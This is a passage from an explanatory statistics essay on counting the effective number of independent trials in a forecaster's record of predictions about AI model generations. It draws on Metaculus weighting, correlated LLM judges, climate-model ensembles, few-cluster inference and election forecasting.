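An analyst can also skip the correlations and give each prediction a weight. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* sets out such a system for a 2024 tournament between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters. An independent question has a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question has this weight:

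weight = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

The largest group in the tournament had six questions, which together counted as 2.4. Treating each generation in the example record as a group of six makes the whole record worth 9.6 trials, the same as the basic formula with ρ = 0.3. That agreement is a coincidence of group size. Setting the group's total weight equal to N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] shows the correlation that the rule implies:

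| Questions in group | Weight of each | Weight of group | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

There is no obvious reason why questions in a pair should be so much more alike than questions in a large group. The rule also sets no upper limit on the number of trials. With 60 predictions on each generation, it would count the example record as 23 trials, while ρ = 0.3 would allow at most 13 however many questions the forecaster added. This hardly matters for small groups, but a forecaster who knew the rule could raise the count by splitting predictions into smaller and smaller parts.

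Metaculus uses 15 questions about mpox to explain why weights are needed. Each asked whether a particular country would confirm a case of one strain by the end of 2024. If the disease spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if health authorities contained it, most would be no. Counting the group as 15 independent questions would therefore overstate the evidence, but counting it as one would understate it, because the forecaster still has to judge which countries are most at risk. The formula would count the group as 3.75 questions, though Metaculus designed it for questions with a tighter logical connection.

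For questions that are merely similar, such as two politicians' approval ratings in successive months, Metaculus set the weights by judgement. It acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often subjective and that reasonable people might choose different weights. About 60% of the questions received weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

Metaculus gives repeated questions weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The same question asked about four generations in a row would therefore count as 2.1 questions, close to the 1.9 from the formula for successive generations with r = 0.5. Metaculus chose these weights partly because the programs in the tournament could see other people's forecasts when a question was repeated, a reason that doesn't apply to most prediction records.

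Weights can change the score as well as the count. One of Metaculus's programs rose from 13th place to 6th after weighting, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. In the example record, all 24 weights are equal, so the success rate stays at 92%. In a record with unequal weights, the choice of weights could decide whether a forecaster looks good. Metaculus planned to set the weights when each question opened.

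The methods differ mainly in what they require:

| Method | What the analyst must supply | Trials in the example record | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correlation | One ρ and the cluster sizes | 16, 9.6 or 6 | Clusters with little connection to each other |
| Full table | A correlation for each kind of pair | 3.7 | Related generations, shared tests, comparisons between models |
| Eigenvalues | Correlations measured over many cases | 3.7 or 8.2 | Panels of models that answer the same questions |
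| Judgement weights | The groups alone | 9.6 | Large, mixed sets of questions with no data on correlation |

Most of the gap between 9.6 and 3.7 comes from the assumptions, not the methods. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the count from 9.6 to 6.9, and adding correlation between generations lowers it further to 3.7. Even with ρ at 0.3, a correlation of 0.1 between all the generations would lower the count to 5.6. An analyst who reports a range for ρ should therefore also state the assumed correlation between clusters.

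### Tests on panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and combine several judges hoping their mistakes will cancel out. All the judges see the same items, so researchers can measure the correlations between their mistakes, which a forecaster has to guess. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

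The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the equal-correlation formula gives an effective sample size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Using the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 4.17, gives 9/4.17, or 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, although independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have produced even one such item.

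The values 2.18 and 2.16 agree closely even though the correlations between individual pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The formula works when pairs are unequally correlated, as long as the analyst uses the right average.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) show in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* how much the effective number depends on the choice of eigenvalue formula. They used five small open models, each with two styles of instruction, as ten judges that picked the better of two responses. With an average correlation of 0.206, the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, but the formula that squares the eigenvalues gave 6.74. This gap has the same cause as the one between 3.7 and 8.2 in the example record. Anyone who quotes an effective number should say which formula produced it.

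These values compare finished models, so they don't carry over to prediction records, but some of the lessons do. One is that measuring a correlation takes a lot of data. Kohli's count stabilized after about 200 items, and no developer will ever release 200 model generations for a forecaster to predict.

Choosing models from different companies may not add much independence. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had an effective sample size of 1.93, lower than that of the original nine. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Pairs that combined a leading model with a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. A forecaster who spreads predictions over several leading companies may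 therefore gain less independence than one who also covers other kinds of models, although independence ultimately depends on the forecaster's errors, not the models'.

A higher effective count can also go with worse decisions. Hossain and colleagues built test sets with a growing share of items on which judges with a shared bias backed the wrong response together. As that share rose to 20%, the correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective count rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Decisions with strong majorities were correct 90% of the time when the share was 5%, but only 79% of the time when it was 20%. The correlation probably fell partly because the biased judges disagreed with the others more often, so low or negative correlations between the two groups offset the high ones within each group.

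A prediction record could contain one tightly correlated cluster and many loosely correlated predictions. The average correlation would seem low enough to ignore, but if the next model resembled that cluster, the record would contain very little independent evidence of how well the forecaster would predict it. A single effective sample size would not show this, so it can't replace a list of the clusters.

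### What climate scientists found

Climate scientists have dealt with related models for much longer. Research centres submit climate models to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has run in numbered rounds since 1995. Many of the models share code, and some centres submit several versions of one model. If 20 models predict the same warming, scientists have to decide how many independent predictions to count.

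Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit attempt at such a count. They compared the climate simulated by 24 CMIP3 models for 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity. They then removed the part of each map that resembled the average error of all the models, to see what similarity remained.

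One of their counts uses the squared eigenvalues of the correlations between maps, and it came to about 7.5 models. The other uses the spread of correlations between the models' errors at one place and the same models' errors at a distant place. The fewer independent models there are, the more these correlations vary by chance. After a standard transformation, their variance is 1/(M − 3) for M independent models. They found a variance of about 1/6, which implies about nine models.

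Adding more models provided little new information. Twelve models contained about 75% of the information in all 24, and a 25th would have added between 1% and 1.5%. Nine pairs of models had clearly related errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet leaving out six of these closely related models changed the effective count by less than 10%, because most of the similarity was shared across the whole field, much as it is among AI judges.

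When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the eigenvalue count fell to between three and four. This lower figure is the better guide for a prediction record, because someone who relies on the models' average needs to know how far they could all be wrong together. Removing the common error shows only how the models differ from each other. Even three to four may be too high, since the formula behind it gives less weight to weak correlations. Before the removal, pairs of models had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.4, the equal-correlation formula makes 24 models equivalent to 2.4 independent ones.

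Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object to the figure of about eight for a related reason. The CMIP3 models' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. If that range came from eight independent estimates scattered around the truth, the chance that all eight fell on the same side of it would be only 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128, so scientists could be 99% sure that the truth lay inside the range. Annan and Hargreaves find that much confidence unrealistic for models with so many shared limitations. With three or four independent estimates, the chance of missing the truth would be 1 in 4 or 1 in 8, which is easier to believe.

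Annan and Hargreaves prefer to start from a definition. Two models are independent, given what a researcher already knows, if learning about one would not change the researcher's expectations about the other. They suggest imagining the results of several climate models with the names removed. If seeing the named results of one Japanese model would help a researcher pick out another Japanese model from the unnamed results, the researcher doesn't regard the two as independent. An AI forecaster could try this with anonymous tables of test scores. The answer depends on what the researcher knows, and they accept that someone who knows nothing about the models' origins will treat them all as independent.

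### Weighting by descent or by output

*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews three ways to identify related climate models, based on the history of their code, the similarity of their results and the correlation between their errors.

Climate models with a shared history often produce similar results. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models purely by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied. The resulting groups contained models from the same institution, models that shared an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. The similarity between successive versions supports the idea that correlation passes from one generation to the next.

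Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, grouped models by code ancestry instead. They used published literature to trace the code of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties. They then gave less weight to models with many relatives. This partly removed a puzzling rise in the models' climate sensitivity between two rounds of the project, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

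Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result from the models' output in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*. They used 218 simulations from CMIP6, an archive in which some models had as many as 50 runs and others had one. When they weighted each model family equally, the median climate sensitivity in CMIP6 fell by 0.43 °C, closer to that of CMIP5. Much of the apparent change between rounds may therefore have come from differences in how many simulations each group submitted. A forecaster's success rate is skewed in the same way if they wrote many predictions about the generations that went well.

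Models may agree because they are right, which is the argument against weighting them by how similar their outputs are. Annan and Hargreaves point out that two models can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from reality. If each is within 1 °C of the true temperature, they are within 2 °C of each other, whoever built them. A rule that penalises similarity would discount two excellent models and favour a bad one for being different. Two models may also give similar results through different mechanisms, and so be independent.

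Weighting by descent avoids penalising accuracy, but Abramowitz and colleagues note that records of models' development are poor and that version numbers mean different things at different centres. Even a complete history wouldn't show how much weight to remove. Shared code is harmless where it represents well-established physics, which every good model should contain. But Abramowitz and colleagues also cite Boé's finding that sharing even one identical component, such as an ocean model, makes two models' results measurably closer.

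Correlating models' errors avoids treating two models as dependent just because both are right. But the expected correlation between the errors of unrelated models isn't always zero. If the weather in the observed period was partly due to chance, that chance affects every model's error, and the errors of two independent models would correlate at 0.5. The AI forecasts of yes-or-no questions had the same problem, with a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of forecasters who knew nothing.

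Merrifield and colleagues describe another answer to the objection. An earlier version of their method used the same climate features to measure both accuracy and similarity, so models that improved could be mistaken for copies of each other. Later versions use separate features for each, and they check the resulting families against what they know about the models' origins. This reduces the problem, but it depends on finding features that reflect kinship and not just accuracy. Ignoring kinship is also risky. Abramowitz and colleagues mention work in which a group of models chosen for accuracy alone gave a worse average than a group chosen at random.

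They recommend testing any set of weights on cases not used to choose it. One way is to treat one model as the real world, set the weights for the other models using its past, and check whether those weights improve predictions of its future. This test can't detect biases that all the models share. A prediction record with four generations has too few cases for such a test, so there is good reason to keep its weights simple and fix them in advance.

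The objection about accuracy is even stronger for prediction records than in climate science. Alder 1, Birch 1 and Alder 2 all have six hits out of six. Grouping generations by similar results would merge these three, and a flawless record would always count as a single trial. Clusters should therefore be based on descent and on events that could have reversed several results together. Similarity between the models' answers can still help find related models that a developer hasn't disclosed.

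When nobody knows in advance what the models will be used for, Abramowitz and colleagues suggest one model per institution, with two exceptions. Near-copies from different institutions should share a vote, and clearly different models from one institution can each have their own. Without the exceptions, the example record would contain two trials. With them, Alder 2 could have its own vote because of its new reward method, but Birch 2 would have to share that vote if Birch had trained it on Alder 2's outputs.

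## What a handful of generations can and cannot show

With ρ at 0.3, the example record counts as 9.6 independent trials. Putting that effective sample size into the usual formula for a margin of error gives a standard error of 8.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the forecaster's long-run success rate. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats 0.3 as a known value. With only four generations, nobody knows how much success rates vary from one generation to the next, and the interval has to allow for that uncertainty too.

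### Four averages, three degrees of freedom

The simplest way to allow for dependence among the predictions is to work from the four generations' success rates. As the comparison of units showed, these give a standard error of 8.3 points and a 95% margin of ±27 points, so the interval runs from 65% to 100%. The ordinary formula, which treats all 24 predictions as independent, would give 81% to 100%.

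The margin is so wide because four values give a poor estimate of how much a quantity varies. Even if success rates followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. The multiplier therefore comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of values that can still vary once their average is fixed. Four averages have three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 3.18. With the usual 1.96, a "95%" interval would contain the true value only about 86% of the time.

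Even 65% isn't a firm lower limit. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb trace this use of cluster averages to the economists Ibragimov and Müller, whose proof assumes that results within a cluster are only weakly related. A single shock to the whole cluster, such as a botched training run, breaks that assumption. Success rates would then be near 100% for most generations and very low for a few, which is far from a bell curve. A record of four generations could easily miss the bad ones. If Birch 2 had also gone six for six, all four averages would be 100%, so the standard deviation and the width of the interval would both be zero.

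### What economists learned about few clusters

Economists often have data from only a few states, firms or schools. Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller call this the "few clusters" problem in their 2022 slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference*. The theory behind the usual clustered standard errors assumes a very large number of clusters. When there are few, tests too often find effects that don't exist, and confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

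The t distribution helps, but MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb warn that it often doesn't widen the interval enough. Twenty clusters can be enough in favourable cases, but 200 are too few in unfavourable ones, depending mainly on how much the clusters differ from each other. In one simulation, where a single cluster held half of all observations, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. Real studies can have the same imbalance. About half of all US incorporations are in Delaware, so Delaware dominates any comparison of state company laws. A forecaster who makes most of their predictions about one famous model has a similarly unbalanced record.

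Comparing kinds of generation is even riskier. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the forecaster does better on models with a new reward method, and only Alder 2 has one. The estimate for such models then equals Alder 2's average, so the usual formula for the standard error includes no variation between generations of that kind. MacKinnon and his co-authors report that in such cases the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

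One remedy is the jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the result changes. In the example record, leaving out any one of the first three generations gives a success rate of 89%, and leaving out Birch 2 gives 100%. These four rates give a jackknife standard error of 8.3 points, the same as before, because the clusters are equal in size and the quantity is a plain average. In less tidy data, the jackknife tends to be more reliable than the most common formula, whose standard errors MacKinnon calls "the worst choice".

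Another remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. The analyst assumes a true success rate, measures how far each generation lies from it, then reverses the sign of some of these gaps, one whole generation at a time, and recalculates the test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how unusual the real result is. The 2008 simulations suggested that the method works with as few as five clusters, which here are generations. *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* later gave conditions under which one version of the test is valid with a small, fixed number of clusters, provided that each is large. A generation with six predictions is a small cluster, however, and four generations allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs.

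### Error bars in small AI evaluations

AI researchers have a related problem when a test has few questions. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked these error bars on simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 rates at random and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size, from 3 questions to 100. With 100 independent questions, the 95% error bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

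The formula fails most obviously for a perfect score. It estimates the variance from the observed rate, so a model that answers every question correctly gets an error bar of zero. For rates just below 100%, the interval extends past 100%, as it does in the example record.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for independent results. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely, and calculates the expected variation from that true rate instead of the observed one. A perfect 18 out of 18 therefore gives an interval from 82% to 100%, not a single point. An analyst can also put an effective sample size into the Wilson formula as a rough adjustment for clustering:

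| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 81–100% | 74–98% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 78–100% | 69–98% |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 74–100% | 61–99% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 70–100% | 52–99% |

The ordinary interval is too optimistic even when all 24 predictions are independent. The Wilson interval corrects the formula, but each row is still calculated as if its ρ were known.

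In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and so did resampling the questions, another popular method. Of the methods they tried on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size. For the example record, the clustered formula gives a standard error of 7.2 points and an interval from 78% to 100%, barely wider than the interval for 24 independent predictions.

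### The sign-flip test

An exact test can check, without an estimate of ρ, whether a forecaster beats a simple baseline such as extending last year's trend. For each generation, the analyst subtracts the baseline's number of correct predictions from the forecaster's. If the forecaster is no better than the baseline, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst can then list every possible pattern of signs and count how many give a total at least as high as the observed total.

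Suppose the forecaster gets 6, 6, 6 and 4 predictions right on the four generations, and the baseline gets 4, 5, 3 and 5. The differences are +2, +1, +3 and −1, for a total of +5. Three of the 16 possible patterns of signs give a total of 5 or more, so the p-value is 3/16, or about 0.19. This is weak evidence that the forecaster is better.

If the forecaster had won in all four generations, only one of the 16 possible win-loss patterns would have matched the result, for a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. That is the lowest p-value possible with four generations, so four are never enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five wins out of five give 1/32, or about 0.03. If the analyst would also have counted a clear loss as a finding, the test is two-sided and these p-values double, so it takes at least six generations to get below 0.05.

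The number of predictions in each generation does not affect this limit. A forecaster who beats the baseline by 60 to 0 in four straight generations gets the same 1/16 as one who wins each by a single prediction. The test has to ignore the margin of each win to work however strongly the predictions within a generation are correlated.

The generations still have to be independent of one another. If something about each developer affects both of its generations, the analyst should flip Alder's two differences together and Birch's two together. That leaves four patterns, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/4.

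The test also needs wins and losses of the same size to be equally likely when the forecaster has no real advantage. Suppose a forecaster beats the baseline by one prediction in six generations out of seven, but loses by six in the seventh. On average the two are equal, but the forecaster has a 54% chance of winning four times in a row, (6/7)^4, rather than the 6% the test assumes. Someone who always predicts steady progress could have a record like this if progress occasionally stalls. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb give a similar warning about tests that reshuffle which clusters received a treatment. These tests can fail if the treatment wasn't random or if the treated clusters differ systematically from the rest, though many researchers believe they are always exact.

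Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse, such as epidemics and house prices. On long-range questions about a simulated strategy game, more capable models gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy across 28 models. Some of the models were near-copies of each other, so the researchers sorted them into 16 release lineages and kept the most capable model from each. The correlation strengthened to −0.68. It was also negative in all 10,000 panels they made by picking one model per lineage at random.

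They then looked at one company at a time, using the game questions about the quantities most prone to decline. For each company, they compared the correlation between capability scores and forecasting results with the correlations they got by pairing the two at random. OpenAI's ten models had a correlation of −0.80 and a p-value of 0.008. Anthropic's five had a similar correlation, −0.82, but with half as many models the p-value was 0.13, too high to be convincing.

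Merrill and colleagues call 0.13 the lowest p-value that five models can produce, but their formula, 2/N! for N models, gives about 0.017. The p-value for the OpenAI result may also be too low, because the test treats all ten models as independent even though three of them are GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Before Birch 2 came out, the forecaster in the example had a perfect record of 18 out of 18. Suppose that results within a generation always come out alike, so the record amounts to three independent successes. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of G successes in a row is (1 − q)ᴳ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is:

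highest compatible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/G)

| Independent successes, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |

Counting the record as 18 predictions rules out failure rates above 15%, while counting it as three generations rules out only rates above 63%. The failure of a third of the predictions about Birch 2 would have surprised someone relying on the 15% limit, but it was well within the 63% limit.

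For long records, the limit is roughly 3/G, so halving it takes about twice as many generations. Bringing it below 10% takes 29 successes in a row, or nearly 15 years of perfect predictions at Alder and Birch's combined pace of two generations a year. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 successes.

The limit of 53% is the highest failure rate that four successes don't rule out. Many lower rates fit the record better, so the limit doesn't mean that the forecaster probably fails half the time. But four successes can't support a claim that a method is 90% reliable. If the forecaster bases that claim on other knowledge, such as an understanding of how developers train models, they have to defend that knowledge directly.

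### How long it takes to judge an election forecaster

Presidential elections have the same shortage of independent trials. More state results can't remove the variance that comes from errors shared across states, so Grimmer and colleagues asked how many elections it would take to recognise a good forecaster. They compared a pundit who flips a coin with a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, which matches the website FiveThirtyEight's record of three out of four.

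After one election, the forecaster is ahead with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and behind with probability 12.5%. Otherwise they are tied. The chance that the forecaster has more correct calls than the pundit doesn't reach 95% until there have been 24 elections, which take 96 years. The wait depends heavily on skill:

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
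| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

These figures assume that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes, which makes the task look easier than it is. Comparing the forecaster with a single coin-flipping pundit makes it harder, because the pundit can get lucky. Without that comparison, a 75%-accurate forecaster needs only nine elections for a 95% chance of getting more than half right.

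Telling two serious forecasters apart is much harder than showing that one does better than a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, and compared it with forecasts that were wrong by design. Separating the true model from *The Economist*'s forecast took more than 1,000 elections when they were scored on the error in predicted electoral votes, but only 21 when they were scored on the accuracy of the probabilities for each state. State results therefore help a great deal with some comparisons, but 21 presidential elections still take 84 years.

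In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecast, replied to this argument. He agrees that there are too few elections to rank reasonable forecasts by their accuracy, but disagrees that it takes decades to show that they beat a coin. The comparison with the coin-flipping pundit counts only whether a forecast picked the winner, while forecasters also predict the margin. A model that correctly expects a landslide has shown more than one that picks the winner of a close race, but a win-or-lose score treats them the same.

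Others made similar points in the same exchange. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight noted that a coin-flipper wouldn't know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic. He suggested a harder baseline, which was how each state voted last time. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, suspected that anyone who bet according to coin flips would lose a lot of money. Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster with 85% accuracy who started in 1980 could not be shown to beat the coin-flipper until 2028, and that showing the forecaster beats a better-informed pundit would take even longer.

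The 2024 election shows why the choice of score matters. In *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not "giving up"* (2025), Gelman defends forecasts that gave Donald Trump and Kamala Harris almost equal chances. Nate Silver's forecast was exactly 50–50, so it would have earned the same score whoever won. A predicted vote share can still be wrong, as when the polling site Real Clear Politics had both candidates at 48.5% and Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points.

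Gelman is right that margins carry information that a list of winners doesn't. Likewise, a forecaster who predicts an AI test score of 62% can learn more from the result than one who predicts "over 50%". But using margins doesn't increase the number of elections, and if every state's polls lean the same way in one year, the errors in the predicted margins do too. Beating a coin flip is also easy for someone forecasting AI progress when test scores have risen for years. A more useful comparison is with someone who extends the trend. That is closer to the contest between two serious forecasters, where Gelman and Grimmer's team agree that accuracy alone can't show who is better.

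### One precise prediction

So far the aim has been to estimate a long-run success rate or show an average advantage over a baseline, and both need many generations. A Bayesian could reply that the aim is often to choose between two theories, and one generation may be enough for that. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one theory over another, by dividing the result's probability under the first theory by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds someone gave the first theory beforehand by this ratio gives their new odds.

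Suppose Alder is about to release a third generation, Alder 3. One theory says that the new reward method will keep raising scores, and predicts 62% on a programming test. Another says that the gain was a one-off, and predicts 45%. Under either theory, the score should follow a bell curve around the prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points. Alder 3 scores 60%, so the first theory is off by 2 points and the second by 15:

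likelihood ratio = exp[(15² − 2²) / (2 × 3²)] ≈ 215,000

If the forecasters had predicted only whether Alder 3 would score over 50%, the ratio would have been about 21. The precise predictions were riskier, because a score of 53% or 54% would have counted against both theories, but they made the result much more informative.

The ratio of 215,000 depends on the standard deviation of 3 points, which the analyst has to estimate. An estimate based on four earlier misses is uncertain, so the analyst should replace the bell curve with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This lowers the ratio to about 110. If such predictions actually tend to miss by 10 points, the ratio is only 3. The shortage of generations therefore weakens this evidence too, although a ratio of 110 is still strong evidence from one model.

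This evidence applies only to the two theories compared. A third theory that also predicted about 60%, perhaps on the assumption that the test questions would leak, would fit the result equally well. The result also doesn't show how often the winning theory's predictions will be correct for other developers or training methods.

### Six hits with one cause

Likelihood ratios don't remove the problem of shared causes. Suppose an optimist gives each of six predictions about a generation a 90% chance, and a sceptic gives each a 50% chance. If the predictions are independent, six hits favour the optimist by (0.9/0.5)⁶, or about 34 to 1.

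Now suppose both agree that everything depends on whether a new training method works. If it does, each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The optimist is sure that the method works, while the sceptic thinks it is as likely to fail. The sceptic still gives each prediction a 50% chance, but the six now stand or fall together:

- The optimist's probability of six hits is 0.9⁶, or 0.531.
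- The sceptic's is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 0.266.

The ratio is 2. It would have been 1.8 after a single hit and would still be 2 after sixty, because hits can only show that the method worked, and the sceptic had already given that a 50% chance.

In the example record, the forecaster has 22 hits and two misses, a success rate of 92%, but how strongly this favours the optimist depends on how many of the predictions are independent. If all 24 are independent, the record favours the optimist by about 16,500 to 1. If each of the four generations depends on its own method, the ratio is about 16 to 1. If all four depend on the same method, it is 2 to 1.

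Birch 2's four hits and two misses favour the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1 if the predictions are independent. A shared cause reverses this to almost 2 to 1 in favour of the optimist, because four hits out of six would be very unlikely if the method had failed.

### When the answer depends on the prior

An analyst who doesn't know how strongly results cluster can include that uncertainty in a Bayesian model. The one that worked in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions also suits a prediction record, with generations in place of groups of questions. It has three levels:

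1. The forecaster has an overall success rate, θ.
2. Each generation has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with average θ. A number d controls how tightly the generations' rates gather around θ.
3. Each prediction about a generation comes true with that generation's rate.

In this model, ρ = 1/(1 + d). A large d makes all generations alike, and a d near zero makes each of them almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. If every value of θ is equally plausible at the start, the example record gives these results:

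| Assumed ρ | 95% interval for θ | Probability of the record, relative to ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74–97% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 71–98% | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 62–98% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 49–97% | 0.99 |

The last column shows that the record provides little evidence about ρ. The results are almost exactly as likely under a value of 0.6 as under 0.3, and more than a third as likely under complete independence. Yet the bottom of the interval falls from 74% to 49% as ρ rises. Because the results can't settle which value is right, the choice has to depend mostly on the analyst's prior (the beliefs held before seeing the results).

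Two people can apply the same correct arithmetic to the same 24 results and get different intervals for θ because they started with different probabilities for 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Someone who starts by giving the three values equal probabilities ends up giving them 27%, 37% and 36%, and gets a combined interval of about 56% to 98%. Someone who starts by giving 80% to 0.1 and 10% to each of the others gets about 64% to 98%.

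Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that priors can be controversial, and they use broad ones so that the data determine the answer as far as possible. Their intervals also generally did no worse than the usual ones when the prior didn't match the truth. But a prior that is broad for one quantity can strongly favor some values of another. Their prior for d gives ρ a 63% chance of being above 0.5. That may suit groups of related test questions, but 0.5 is near the top of the range for predictions about scores. The prior would hardly matter with hundreds of clusters, but with four generations, anyone who reports a Bayesian interval should also report the prior for ρ and show how far the interval moves when that prior changes.

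## Three published records recounted

Published prediction records are messier than the example record. Many of their forecasts are numbers, not statements that come true or fail, and their authors seldom list the models that settled each one. An honest report can still fit the essentials into one sentence: the number of predictions, the number correct, the generations and lineages that settled them, and a range for the effective number of trials. For the example record, the sentence would be:

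The forecaster got 22 of 24 predictions right across four generations from two lineages. This record provides about as much evidence as 6 to 16 independent trials if the generations are unrelated.

The range comes from setting ρ at 0.6 and 0.1. The recounts below use the same two values, with 0.3 in the middle.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked the public at the end of 2024 to forecast the coming year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the questions and the 421 people who answered between 30 November and 20 January. Five questions asked for the best score that any system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

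| Benchmark | Subject | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

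(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.)

The number of correct forecasts depends on what counts as close. Epoch AI considers four of the five good and calls Cybench the exception. Only three are correct if the allowed error is 10 percentage points, or 0.1 on RE-Bench, because the OSWorld forecast missed by almost 13 points. That forecast would have counted as correct under the 66.3% figure that Epoch AI first published and later corrected. Nobody set a tolerance in advance, so the report should give both counts.

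Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on Cybench, which match two of the five results. It also reports 66.3% on OSWorld, so one model appeared to have settled three of the five questions until the OSWorld result was corrected. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's article doesn't name the systems behind the FrontierMath result or the corrected OSWorld result. The five results therefore come from at least two generations and at most four.

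The RE-Bench result also differs slightly from the survey question, which covered all seven tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) omits two that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Google DeepMind calculated its error bars by repeatedly drawing 16 runs from a set of 24. The error bars measure how much luck affects one model's score, but not how much the score could have changed if Google's training had gone differently. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten 1.13 if someone had tested them.

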